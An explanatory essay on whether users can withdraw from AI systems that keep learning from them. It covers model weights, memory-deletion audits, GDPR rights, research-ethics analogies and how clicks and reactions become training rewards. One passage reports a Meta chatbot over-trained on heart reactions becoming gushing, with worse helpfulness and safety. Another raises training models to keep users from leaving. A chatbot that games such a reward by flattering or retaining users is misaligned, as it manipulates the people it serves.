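# Whether people can meaningfully withdraw from AI systems that keep learning from their users

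## What it means to withdraw from a system that keeps learning

A continually learning system is an AI system that its operator keeps updating after release, based on its users' behaviour. An update may change the underlying model, a store of notes about each user, or both. Withdrawal means ending or reversing one's participation in such a system by withdrawing consent, objecting, opting out, requesting deletion or leaving.

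By the time a person wants to withdraw, the service has usually logged her activity, saved facts from it, or used it to slightly change a model that all its users share. A company can easily delete a log entry, but nobody has a comparably simple way to undo a slight change to a shared model. Much of the confusion about withdrawal comes from treating these as the same task.

### Training, weights and checkpoints

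A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, together with code that applies them. Engineers call the numbers weights, or more broadly parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection in a neural network, a layered structure loosely inspired by the brain.

Training is the process that sets a model's weights. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model learning to finish the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first, its guesses are close to random. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly and tries again on another sentence. After millions of sentences, the model gives "right", "around" or "back" a high probability. Later stages of training often score the model's behaviour with a number called a reward,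 then adjust the weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely.

A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights. The operator can put one checkpoint into service and later replace it with another.

Using a model does not change its weights unless the developer trains it further, as many services do. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. The makers of the coding tool Cursor work on a much shorter cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how they collect users' responses to the current checkpoint of their coding model, turn the responses into rewards, update all the weights, test the result and deploy it, sometimes every five hours.

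Even a system that keeps learning from its users updates its weights in rounds, not while someone is typing, and each round starts from the weights the previous one produced. A person who asks in June to withdraw her data may have contributed to a round in April, and dozens more rounds may have followed.

### Where a person's behaviour ends up

In a hypothetical case, a person uses an assistant every day for 30 days, rejecting many of its suggestions and mentioning a health condition in passing. She opts out of training on day 30 but keeps using the assistant until she closes her account on day 60. The operator trains on conversations by default and released several new checkpoints during her first month. By day 30, traces of her behaviour are in the operator's logs, the assistant's memory and the model's weights.

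The logs record what she typed, what the assistant answered, and what she accepted or turned down. They are ordinary stored data, and the operator can find them through her account. Copies in a training dataset can be harder to find. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data-protection authority, accepts that a company need not keep names in such a dataset just so people can withdraw later, provided it told them so and they agreed.

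Memory is a set of notes about the user that the assistant consults when it answers, and it is separate from the chat logs. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a saved memory that came from it, or vice versa. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from every source where it appears, which can include files and connected apps.

It also matters when a user decides to withdraw. For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an assistant to forget something. Users of the main assistants can switch off memory for the whole account, delete single items, or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to memory. The temporary chat is the cleanest option, but a user has to choose it before she speaks, so it doesn't help someone who regrets a disclosure an hour later.

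*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how well deletion from memory works in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. The researchers invented two users whose profiles covered 83 kinds of personal attribute, with deliberately uncommon values so that a correct answer would point to memory rather than general knowledge. After these users had ordinary conversations with each assistant, followed by complete deletion, direct questions still drew out the true value in 26.7% of ChatGPT's responses, 23.8% of Copilot's, 13.4% of Replika's, 0.6% of Claude's and none of Gemini's.

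These numbers are tentative. In a second run, where the planted text included cues such as "remember", Copilot's rate after deletion was only 1.9%, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent fault in its deletion control. The sample was also small, with only two invented users. Some of the leakage may reflect delay, because OpenAI allows up to 30 days to delete information drawn from past chats after a user turns that feature off. But the audit also found that users cannot easily check what a system has retained. ChatGPT's visible memory listed 39.8% of the attributes, and asking about each one in turn revealed another 31.3 percentage points.

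The weights are different because all users share them. In the example, the operator's training process used the woman's rejections to make certain suggestions less likely, for her and for all other users. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training data, only adjusted parameters. CNIL likewise describes the contribution of each piece of data as diffuse, but adds that some models contain personal data that people can extract, and that this is generally true of large language models built on public sources. The two statements are compatible, because a model that holds no copy of her sentences may still be able to reproduce a particular fact about her. More often, her data leaves only a faint tendency in the model that nobody could recognise as hers.

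Users often cannot tell where an answer came from. CNIL warns that people may think a model has learned something about them when the system has looked it up on the web or in an attached knowledge base. If the assistant brings up the woman's health condition on day 31, its memory is the more likely source, so clearing that memory is the right first step.

### Ways of withdrawing

A person can withdraw in several ways, which require different things of the company. Withdrawing consent revokes a permission that she gave earlier and that the company relied on. She can object when the company never needed her permission because it relied on its own interests or the public's; she gives reasons why it should stop, and it may sometimes refuse. An opt-out is a setting or request that stops a use of data that is otherwise on by default. A request for erasure asks the company to delete data it already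 holds about her. Leaving means that she stops using the service, but unless she also closes her account or asks for something, the company may have no duty to act.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, gives people rights to withdraw consent, to object to the use of their data and to have it erased. A company may offer an opt-out setting to honour one of those rights, or may offer it voluntarily.

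A person can have one of these options without having the others. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, includes a contributor called Sabrina who did not want her work to train AI models. She could not refuse that use without giving up her place in the community, and she said nobody should read her continued work as consent.

### Five aims

A person who withdraws may want any of several outcomes, and these are worth separating because a company can deliver one and fail at another:

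1. No further collection. The operator stops gathering data about her.
2. Deletion of stored records. The operator deletes the logs, memories and copies that it already holds.
3. Removal of influence on the model. The weights become what they would have been without her data, or close to it.
4. No inference about her from others' data. The operator does not use what it learned from other people to work out facts about her.
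5. No training on the withdrawal itself. The operator does not use her refusals, her opt-out or her departure as material for further training.

*Federated Learning and Unlearning for Recommendation with Personalized Data Sharing* (2026) divides "unsharing" into two tasks, removing the data from the server and removing its influence from the trained model. In its system, removing the data takes one line of set subtraction, but removing its influence requires a separate training procedure.

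*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) also compares two formal definitions of what a deletion guarantee means. Deletion-as-confidentiality sets a stricter limit on how much difference the deleted data may make, but it applies only to people who do not communicate with the outside world. Deletion-as-control is less strict, takes effect as soon as the person deletes, and also covers people who communicate freely with others. Most users do, so the stricter guarantee is often unavailable to them.

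The 30-day user shows how far the aims can come apart.

Her opt-out on day 30 stops one use of the data the operator collects, but not the collection itself. For the next 30 days, the assistant still receives everything she types, and the operator may still log it and add to the memory it keeps about her. Collection through her account ends only when she closes it on day 60.

Suppose the operator then promptly deletes her logs and memories. The model's weights do not change. Training in her first month used her rejections, and every later checkpoint builds on that training. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, call this persistence part of a "temporality problem", in which a person gives consent at one moment but cannot take it back in the same way unless the model is completely retrained. Researchers have developed methods that require less computation, called machine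 unlearning, which change a trained model so that it resembles one trained without certain data.

Deleting the records first can make it harder to find out what the model has retained about a person. CNIL suggests that a company which still has its training data might look the person up there before testing the model. Once the records are gone, the company has to rely on the general type of data it used and on trial questions to the model. Future collection creates a smaller conflict of the same kind, because a company that wants to be sure of leaving someone's data out may need to keep a record of that person's objection.

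The faint tendency described above seems too small to matter when it comes from one user among millions, or at least anyone who wants it removed should have to explain what harm it does. This argument is weaker for a health condition that the model can repeat, and weaker still when many similar people leave together.

Nothing the 30-day user deletes stops the operator from inferring things about her from other people's data. Pistilli and Trevelin retell the story of Target, an American retailer whose algorithm identified pregnant customers by purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. A father complained that his teenage daughter was receiving advertisements for baby products, and later found out that she was pregnant. The algorithm could link the daughter's purchases to pregnancy because they fit a pattern common among pregnant shoppers. In the same way, if the 30-day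 user comes back under a new account, a few innocuous remarks might be enough for the operator's system to guess the condition she had erased. The operator could make the same guess about someone who had never used the service, which is a fair reason not to blame it for keeping something she tried to take back. But deleting her data still does not help her if she wanted the company not to know about the condition.

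Withdrawing also creates records of behaviour that may be valuable, including the woman's month of rejections, her opt-out and her closed account. Jackson and colleagues report that an update to their model reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, so they already judge updates partly by whether users are displeased. A company that counts dissatisfied messages can also count closed accounts and train its assistant to prevent them. The woman's departure would then help make the product harder for the next person to leave, or perhaps just better, and she may object to both.

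Even if an operator trains on no such signal, removing the influence of people who leave can change the model for those who stay. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) models people who adapt their deletion requests or coordinate them with others. Its experiments on computer vision tasks show that such requests can significantly alter how a model behaves.

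People disagree about how much of this a company must do for it to count as withdrawal. Nicosia, in *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised*, discusses an employee who agreed to appear in her employer's marketing and later changed her mind. The company took her picture off its online channels within 24 hours, but it had already sent out thousands of printed brochures. Nicosia accepts that withdrawal works by stopping future use, but argues that the original consent may not have been valid if the company knew from the start that withdrawal would be largely ineffective. No European regulator has yet ruled on that point.

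A trained model resembles the brochures in that the person's contribution is already out in the world. But the operator usually still holds the model's weights and could retrain them, so removing the contribution is often expensive rather than impossible. The questions are therefore which of the five aims an operator can meet, at what cost, and whether meeting only some of them is enough to make a withdrawal meaningful.

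## Why consent can be taken back, and what research ethics says about data already used

Whether a partial withdrawal is good enough depends on why people should be able to take consent back. Philosophers have offered several reasons, and some apply better to a person's body than to her data. Medical researchers have had to deal with the practical problem for decades, because patients often leave a trial after their results are already in its database.

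### Consent as a continuing permission

Consent makes an otherwise wrong act permissible, as when a customer lets a hairdresser cut her hair. On one view, the permission lasts only as long as the person keeps giving it, as is usually said of sex. Heir (2025), in *Promises and Consent*, contrasts this kind of consent with a promise, which creates a duty that the person who promised cannot readily cancel.

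Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, doubt that continuing consent can explain why people may leave a study. They imagine a furniture maker who agrees to make 500 beds for a hotel by June 1, and to pay a penalty if he is late. By May he may be working only to avoid the penalty. If every agreement needed consent throughout, his contract would be illegitimate, and so would most others. If his contract is legitimate, someone still has to show why research needs continuing consent, as sex does, when making beds under contract does not.

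In *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) treats consent involving a person's own body as a special case. Sun discusses a woman named Jessica who was about to swing into a canyon on a rope. Earlier that day, she had told her boyfriend to push her if she could not jump. At the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and she later said she was glad. Sun argues that he still wronged her. However much Jessica had learned about canyon swinging, she could not have known how she would feel on the cliff, and Sun thinks people have no authority to stop their future selves from protecting their own bodies. In Sun's view, consent of this sort is valid until the person revokes it.

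Sun applies this only to high-stakes consent about the body, and accepts that people can give irrevocable consent about property, for example by making a gift. A record of someone's behaviour fits neither category well. Schaefer and Wertheimer reject the Irish Council for Bioethics' view that a person's biometric data is part of her and so deserves the same protection as her body. They argue that passing on information about someone is different from touching her without her consent, and that we don't think of our hair as part of us once it has been cut off. That seems right, and a log of rejected suggestions is even further from the body than hair is. But a company can use a health record against the person it describes, whereas people who give away a sweater rarely have to worry about what the new owner will learn from it. Schaefer and Wertheimer accept that discrimination, privacy or a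 property claim might justify a separate right to control data and samples.

### Protection against misjudging the future

They give five reasons of their own for letting people leave research without penalty. Researchers know far more about a study than participants do. Even a careful participant cannot predict how unpleasant it will be. Researchers can recruit spare participants in case some leave, but a participant cannot spread her risk across many trials. Research often involves the body, which most societies protect more strictly than property. And the public is more likely to trust researchers if participants can leave.

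Schaefer and Wertheimer compare the right to withdraw from research to the American rule that gives people three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman. The salesman may not offer a discount to customers who give up those three days. A rule like this can be worth having even if some people use it badly.

Schaefer and Wertheimer then argue, less convincingly, that these reasons do not extend to withdrawing data after a study has collected it, because the right to leave is meant to protect people from harm, while deletion is about control. To show when the right to leave might be weaker, they describe patients who receive an experimental treatment and must then complete a quality-of-life questionnaire after one, six and twelve months. They think it might be acceptable to fine patients who skip it, because the questionnaire involves little risk or uncertainty.

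Someone whose conversations go into an AI product's training data is in a different position, because the company knows much more than she does about its plans for them, and neither knows what later models will infer from them. The company can also spread its risk over millions of users, while she has only one medical history. So at least three of the five reasons still apply to her data while the company keeps finding new uses for it. They support a right to stop those new uses, but give much weaker support to a right to undo past ones.

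### What other people lose when someone leaves

A man has no duty to offer to help a friend move a bureau, but once he has offered, he should not walk off while they are carrying it down the stairs. Schaefer and Wertheimer use this example to show that people can acquire obligations by starting something voluntarily, because others come to rely on them.

Chwang (2008) goes further in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, arguing that people should sometimes be free to give up the right to leave. Chwang imagines a safe drug so expensive that a researcher cannot afford to have any participant remove a finger clip during a five-minute test. Unless participants can give up the right to leave for those five minutes, nobody will run the study, and both the people who wanted to take part and those who might have benefited from the results will lose out. Chwang says that forbidding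 this agreement to protect participants' autonomy takes away some of that autonomy.

This argument is persuasive when a study involves only wearing a finger clip for five minutes. It also assumes that people can easily refuse to take part. Chwang thinks they usually can, because most participants could live comfortably without joining a study, whereas most workers need a job. Schaefer and Wertheimer are less optimistic, because participants generally cannot negotiate the terms of a study and researchers could require everyone to give up the right to withdraw.

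Their worry seems more realistic for large consumer services. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a 2019 decision by the German competition authority, which found that Facebook had abused its dominant position by making people accept data collection from other services and websites as a condition of using Facebook. Facebook appealed. If a company requires every user to give up a right, the users' agreement is poor evidence that they wanted to give it up.

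### Leaving a trial without taking the data

The Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors, allowed a person to end an experiment if continuing seemed impossible to him. *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) traces how later codes widened this right. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki lets participants withdraw consent "at any time without reprisal", but that still leaves open what they are withdrawing from.

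People in medical research can stop a treatment and still let researchers collect data about them. *Guidance on Withdrawal of Subjects* (2010), from OHRP, the American office that oversees federally funded research on people, gives the example of a lung cancer trial. Patients receive up to six monthly cycles of chemotherapy, followed by scans and examinations every six months for five years. A patient who stops after the second cycle because of side effects may still agree to the scans. If she refuses, the researchers must stop collecting information about her, including from her medical records.

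The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, requires the trials it regulates to keep the data they have already collected from people who withdraw. The FDA (2008) gives two main reasons: people who leave are often the ones for whom the treatment went badly, and later patients need to know what happened to them.

Removing the data of people who leave a trial can distort its results. Suppose researchers give a useless drug to 100 people and a placebo to another 100, and 50 people in each group get better. Then 20 of the people on the drug who didn't get better leave, and their data is removed. Of the remaining 80, 50 (62.5%) got better, compared with 50% on the placebo, so the useless drug appears to work. If those 20 people left because of side effects, removing their data would also hide the harm. The FDA adds that dishonest researchers could make their results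 look better by encouraging patients who are doing badly to leave.

The usual safeguard is intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who stopped taking the drug. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start. People who stop tend to differ from people who continue, perhaps because they are sicker or because the drug made them feel worse, so leaving them out makes the groups less similar and biases the comparison. Researchers also need to know what happened to these people afterwards, so they ask patients who quit a treatment to stay for the follow-up.

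American rules are more flexible outside drug and device trials. The Office for Human Research Protections lets researchers keep and analyse data from someone who withdraws, provided that the approved study plan covers the analysis. It says they may also delete the data at her request, and gives the example of a study of social networks in a community. If HIPAA, the American health privacy law, applies and someone revokes her authorisation in writing, researchers may continue analysing her health data only as far as the study's integrity requires.

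OHRP also recommends telling people before they join what will happen to their data if they leave. For FDA trials, the University of Utah IRB makes sure that the consent form explains this and does not allow the form to offer to remove their data (*Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*). Participants therefore know when they consent that they cannot fully reverse their choice.

### Samples that outlast any one study

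A biobank stores blood, tissue and health information for many future studies, most of them not yet planned when a donor signs up. Melham and colleagues describe the donor's consent as consent to a system of governance, in which she accepts rules about who may use her samples and who checks their requests. They cite Eriksson and Helgesson (2005) for the point that biobank research causes no direct physical harm, and Holm (2011) for the view that the right to withdraw is unconditional and needs no justification. In *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples*, Helgesson and Johnsson (2005) found that the guidelines they studied contained no explicit argument for extending this right to samples.

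When a donor withdraws, a biobank can destroy her samples, make them anonymous or just stop supplying them to new studies. Destruction is the most complete of these, but the biobank can destroy only what it still holds. An Irish COVID-19 collection, described in *Study protocol for the St James's Hospital, Tallaght University Hospital*, also asks outside researchers to destroy any samples and data they have not yet used, but it does not recall results they have already produced.

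A biobank can make samples anonymous by deleting the code that links them to the donor. This helps a donor who is afraid of being identified, but not one who objects to the research itself, because the research continues. If she changes her mind again, nobody can find her samples.

Limiting withdrawal to new uses protects researchers who have already begun. When a participant withdraws, Norway's HUNT biobank destroys the samples and deletes the data it holds, but it lets current projects keep their copies, with identifying details removed, so that its partners can count on finishing their work. UK Biobank lets people choose between no further contact, no further access to their medical records, and no further use of their samples and information. Even "no further use" leaves completed analyses unchanged, and the biobank keeps some information for audits.

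Melham and colleagues conclude that withdrawing from a biobank amounts to preventing future research with the donor's samples and data, and that biobanks should make this clear from the outset. This is a reasonable compromise when a study has an end, because nobody needs to open the donor's file again after publication.

Stem cell research is harder to fit into this pattern, and more like AI. As *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) points out, scientists can grow a line of these cells indefinitely, send it around the world and turn it into many other products. A company can likewise copy a trained model and build the next one from it. In both cases, a person's contribution can stay in use with no obvious end.

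### How far the comparison with AI products holds

AI products lack much of what makes the research rules acceptable. Researchers follow a written plan that has an end date and an ethics committee's approval. A continually learning system may have no final round of training, and its operator can use old conversations for new purposes without asking an outside committee. Pistilli and Trevelin note that privacy notices can change frequently and that platforms often make no binding promises about how they will use people's data. Consent to a system of governance therefore means little if the company can change that system on its own.

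The commercial purpose matters less than the reason for keeping the data. Drug companies also run trials to make money, and the FDA makes them keep the data of people who leave, partly because it may count against the product. An AI company that keeps a former user's conversations for training usually does so to improve its product, which isn't necessary for people's safety. The FDA's reasoning would fit much better if the company kept a limited record to check whether an update had harmed people.

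Other differences favour the company. Training on a chat log poses no physical risk to anyone, and many of the conversations are trivial. Sun points out that our standards for consent are very low when someone brushes past us on a crowded bus. One user's slight effect on a shared model may be closer to that than to surgery.

### Whether consent can be valid if nobody can undo it

Pistilli and Trevelin argue that AI strains consent in three ways, one of which they call the scope problem. People cannot foresee what a model will produce from their data. A voice actor might agree to let a model use her recordings for audiobooks, and the same model could then generate hate speech or endorse a politician in her voice.

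The temporality problem, which includes the persistence of data in a model's weights, grows as developers retrain the model and other developers train on its output. Each round of training weakens the link between what a person agreed to and what happens to her data. Consent can also reduce a person's later freedom, a problem called the "autonomy trap". For example, someone who shares her financial history may help build a lending system that later refuses her credit. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that people can consent to the first use of their data but cannot meaningfully consent to everything a model might do with it.

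The best reply draws on Chwang's discussion of surgery. Patients can consent to an amputation even though nobody can reverse it. Because it is irreversible, the surgeon has to take more care to find out whether the patient wants it. The patient needs to understand what the surgeon will do and what the main risks are, but she does not need to foresee every consequence. The autonomy trap would also count against mortgages, which restrict what a person can do for decades, yet few people would call a mortgage invalid for that reason.

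This reply shows that irreversibility alone does not make consent invalid. But it does little to justify how most companies ask for data, because Chwang wants a higher standard for choices that people cannot reverse, and a training setting that is on by default sets a lower one. The reply also does not answer the voice actor's complaint. She agreed to audiobooks, so the hate speech falls outside her consent whether or not anyone can remove her recordings from the model.

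Telling people beforehand is therefore necessary but not enough. A person can validly consent to training that nobody can undo if she knows this, has a real chance to refuse, and agrees to a reasonably definite use. If the company tells her she can withdraw at any time but not that the model will keep what it has learned, she has agreed to something different from what will happen. Nicosia's doubt about the printed brochures applies here too. No warning could validate an agreement to let a company use everything it collects, for any purpose, even if she later objects, because nobody knows enough to make that choice.

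Sun's idea that consent is valid until someone revokes it was developed for the body, but it also helps determine when an operator may train on a user's data. Suppose the 30-day user had given properly informed consent to training. The operator then did nothing wrong by training on her conversations from the first month. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent likewise does not make earlier processing unlawful. After day 30, the operator no longer has her permission to train on those conversations again.

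When a user withdraws, the difficult question is what the operator should do about the model it has already trained on her data and still runs. The operator can compare the model to a published study, whose results stay in print after a participant leaves, while the user can compare it to a blood sample still in the freezer. Her comparison is better if the model can repeat her health condition, because the operator still holds a fact about her and may disclose it to others. If her data has only made the model slightly less likely to make certain suggestions, the model is more like the published study, and an operator that warned her in advance has a reasonable case for leaving it unchanged.

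## How clicks, corrections and refusals become training updates

An operator's case for leaving an old model unchanged depends on each user's effect being slight. The size of that effect depends on what the operator records, how it scores each record and how often it trains. Few companies publish these details, but the makers of Cursor have described the process for two of their models, Tab and Composer. Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), but the descriptions of both models use the older name.

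### From a keystroke to a new checkpoint

Tab guesses what a programmer is about to do. Each time she types a character or moves her cursor, the model makes a prediction, and if it is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction as a suggestion. She can press the Tab key to accept it or carry on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report over 400 million requests a day. ("RL" stands for reinforcement learning, which means training by reward.)

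Composer does larger jobs, such as editing files and running commands. Its five-hour training cycle starts in the user's editor, where code records how she responds to the model's work. Jackson and colleagues explain that in each cycle the company collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and turns people's responses into rewards. A training program uses all those rewards together to calculate how to adjust the weights. The developers then run the new version through a set of coding tests before releasing it, in case it has become worse in a way the rewards did not reflect.

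Tab's cycle is shorter. Its developers need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, so they could run 12 to 16 rounds a day. A programmer who decides at breakfast to withdraw yesterday afternoon's session from training may be eight or ten rounds too late.

The company tested its changes to Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Besides the drop in dissatisfied messages mentioned earlier, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how much of the change could be due to chance. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, so the figures describe an older model. These modest improvements came from the ordinary work of people who mostly weren't trying to teach the model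 anything.

### What a rejection is worth

A code editor can use rejections without changing its main model. In 2022, a programmer named Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, had a small separate model that scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. An operator could delete such a filter and keep the main model. Tab's developers wanted a more general approach, so they trained Tab itself to avoid bad suggestions, which means that rejections change the same weights that generate the code.

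Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a simplified reward. The model receives +0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when she rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If p is the chance that she will accept, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is greater than 0.25. Showing nothing always earns 0, so a model that maximises its reward will make a suggestion when p is above 0.25 and otherwise show nothing. The developers can choose a different threshold, t, by setting the reward to 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one.

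Suppose one user accepts 10 suggestions out of 100. Her acceptances add 7.5 to the total (0.75 each) and her 90 rejections subtract 22.5 (0.25 each), for an average of −0.15 per suggestion, which makes suggestions like these rarer. If another user accepts 60 out of 100, his acceptances add 45 and his 40 rejections subtract 10. His average is +0.35, which makes such suggestions more common.

Three rejections cancel one acceptance under this reward. Someone who rejects seven suggestions in ten may feel that she is constantly telling the software to stop, but her average reward is +0.05, so she is still encouraging it slightly.

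Both users share one model, so each user's rewards also affect the suggestions the other gets. If 70% of the suggestions in some situation go to people like her and 30% to people like him, the average reward is zero. If her group's share were slightly larger, training would make the model suggest less in that situation, even to people who would have accepted most of what it offered. If the two groups write different kinds of code, the model may be able to tell them apart and treat them differently.

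Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code, but the results look like what the simple version would predict. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so if people were working in similar situations, they accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from suggestions the model no longer made, which means users' rejections mattered a great deal.

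### From rewards to weights

Tab's developers used a standard result called the policy gradient theorem. A "policy" here is a model regarded as a rule for choosing actions, and the theorem gives the direction in which to change its weights:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

- θ is the full set of weights.
- J(θ) is the average reward that the model earns with those weights.
- s is the situation, such as the state of the user's code.
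- a is the model's action, either a particular suggestion or nothing.
- π(a | s; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s.
- R(s, a) is the reward for that action.
- E means the average over many situations and actions, with the actions drawn from the current model.
- ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest.

The last part of the formula, ∇ log π, is the change to the weights that would make an action more likely. The reward multiplies this change, so a positive reward moves the weights in that direction, a negative reward moves them the opposite way, and a larger reward moves them further.

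In a simplified model, a single weight controls how readily the model shows a suggestion. If it currently shows one half of the time, and turns the weight into a probability with the logistic function, a common S-shaped curve, then ∇ log π for showing the suggestion is 0.5. Each acceptance contributes 0.75 × 0.5 = +0.375 and each rejection contributes −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125. The user who accepts 10% of suggestions pushes the weight down by an average of 0.075 for each one she sees, and the user who accepts 60% pushes it up by an average of 0.175. The training program averages these pushes, multiplies the result by a small step size and changes the weight once. In a real model, it does this for a vast number of weights.

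The adjustment from a single response is mostly noise, since a person may reject a good suggestion because she has just changed her mind. Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to see any progress. At 400 million requests a day, a two-hour cycle covers about 33 million. Cursor does not say whether it trains on all of them, but if it did, a programmer who triggered 1,000 requests would supply about 0.003% of the batch. That supports the operator's claim that her effect is slight. But the training program combines the adjustments from her responses with everyone else's before it changes the model, so no separate part of the model contains her contribution.

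The formula also explains why Cursor releases new versions so quickly. The average has to use actions from the model that the developers are updating. Once they change the weights, earlier rejections apply to a different model's suggestions. Researchers call data from the current version on-policy, and older data makes training less reliable.

Old logs quickly become less useful for this kind of training, so an operator gives up relatively little by deleting them, although it may still want them for other purposes such as finding bugs. Keeping a person's behaviour out of the weights is harder, because the operator has usually trained on it within hours, long before most people would think of asking to withdraw it.

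### When silence counts as a refusal

A rejection is often just the absence of an acceptance rather than something the user does. Jackson and colleagues refer both to suggestions that users reject and to suggestions they don't accept, and don't say how long Tab waits before it counts a suggestion as rejected.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an explicit rule for turning user actions into feedback. RLinf is a software framework for reinforcement learning, and its developers used it to reproduce Cursor's approach with Continue, an open-source coding assistant. They modified Continue to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Continue therefore reports a rejection even if the user is still reading the suggestion after ten seconds or has stopped to answer the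 phone.

RLinf's developers trained on about 3,000 samples of Python code and had another AI model score the completions from 0 to 10. The average score rose from 4.532 to 6.897, which is evidence that the training works when the scores are fairly sensible. The experiment does not show how much harm the ten-second rule does, because its results did not come from people, and scores based on that rule might be much less sensible.

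Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had this problem long before chatbots. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes one for television, built from records of what people had watched. Such records are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour used to guess at preferences that people haven't stated. A viewer may not watch a programme because she dislikes it, has never heard of it or is out that evening. The system still had to take unwatched programmes into account, because the watched ones provided only positive evidence.

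The researchers solved this by separating their guess about what a viewer likes from their confidence in that guess. They set her preference for a programme to 1 if she had watched any of it, and to 0 otherwise. They then gave each guess a confidence of 1 + αr, where r is how many times she had watched the programme and α is a constant. Setting α to 40 worked well, and gives a confidence of 29 for a programme she watched 70% of and 81 for one she watched twice. A programme she never watched has a confidence of 1, so not watching it still counted as weak evidence against it. When the researchers fitted their model, an error about the programme she had watched twice counted 81 times as much as an equal error about one she had never watched.

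*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about chatbots, using the example of a button that copies an answer. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and also bothers to click. Suppose users like 60% of answers and copy 5% of the ones they like. They then copy only 3% of all answers. Users also liked about three in five of the remaining 97%, and a system that treated every missing click as dislike would be wrong about all those answers.

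A developer can also choose not to train on a user's silence. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small language models that did shopping tasks for simulated users and were trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one version the judge was a second model, which read each user's reaction and classed it as a yes, a no or unclear. Silence and leaving without a word both counted as unclear, and the shopping model learned nothing from either.

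Even with this caution, one version of the judge took polite thanks for a failed attempt as approval, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after learning from such mistakes on the first night. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It kept four of five models close to the best achievable result for two weeks, but their performance then declined, apparently because clear verdicts were scarce. In a different test, where customers could not see whether the assistant had done what they asked, 80% of the lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked it. The users were simulated and the models tiny, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial product. The results do suggest why a company would be tempted to count silence, because clear answers are rare and even a clear yes may come from someone who doesn't know that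 the assistant failed.

### Hearts, thumbs and written complaints

Meta has tested a signal similar to the copy button on real users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled those replies 1 and all others 0. They built a dataset of a million examples, raising the share of replies with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict the chance that a reply would receive one.

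That prediction became a reward for the chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the training program adjusted the chatbot's weights towards the one that scored best. The researchers combined the heart reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. The (second) version was also more bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the researchers gave hearts too much weight, the chatbot began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

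Cursor's simplified reward comes directly from the person who saw the suggestion. Meta's system first trains a predictor on whether users heart a reply, then uses it to score replies to other people's prompts. To remove one user's influence completely, Meta would have to remove it from both the predictor and the chatbot. Even if she reads a useful answer and closes the app without reacting, she has supplied an example of a reply that people don't love.

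Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because they correlate with users staying. When the share of replies to a new user that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that she would still be active in her second week were 8% higher. A company can therefore steer a model towards keeping its users without training it on data about who leaves.

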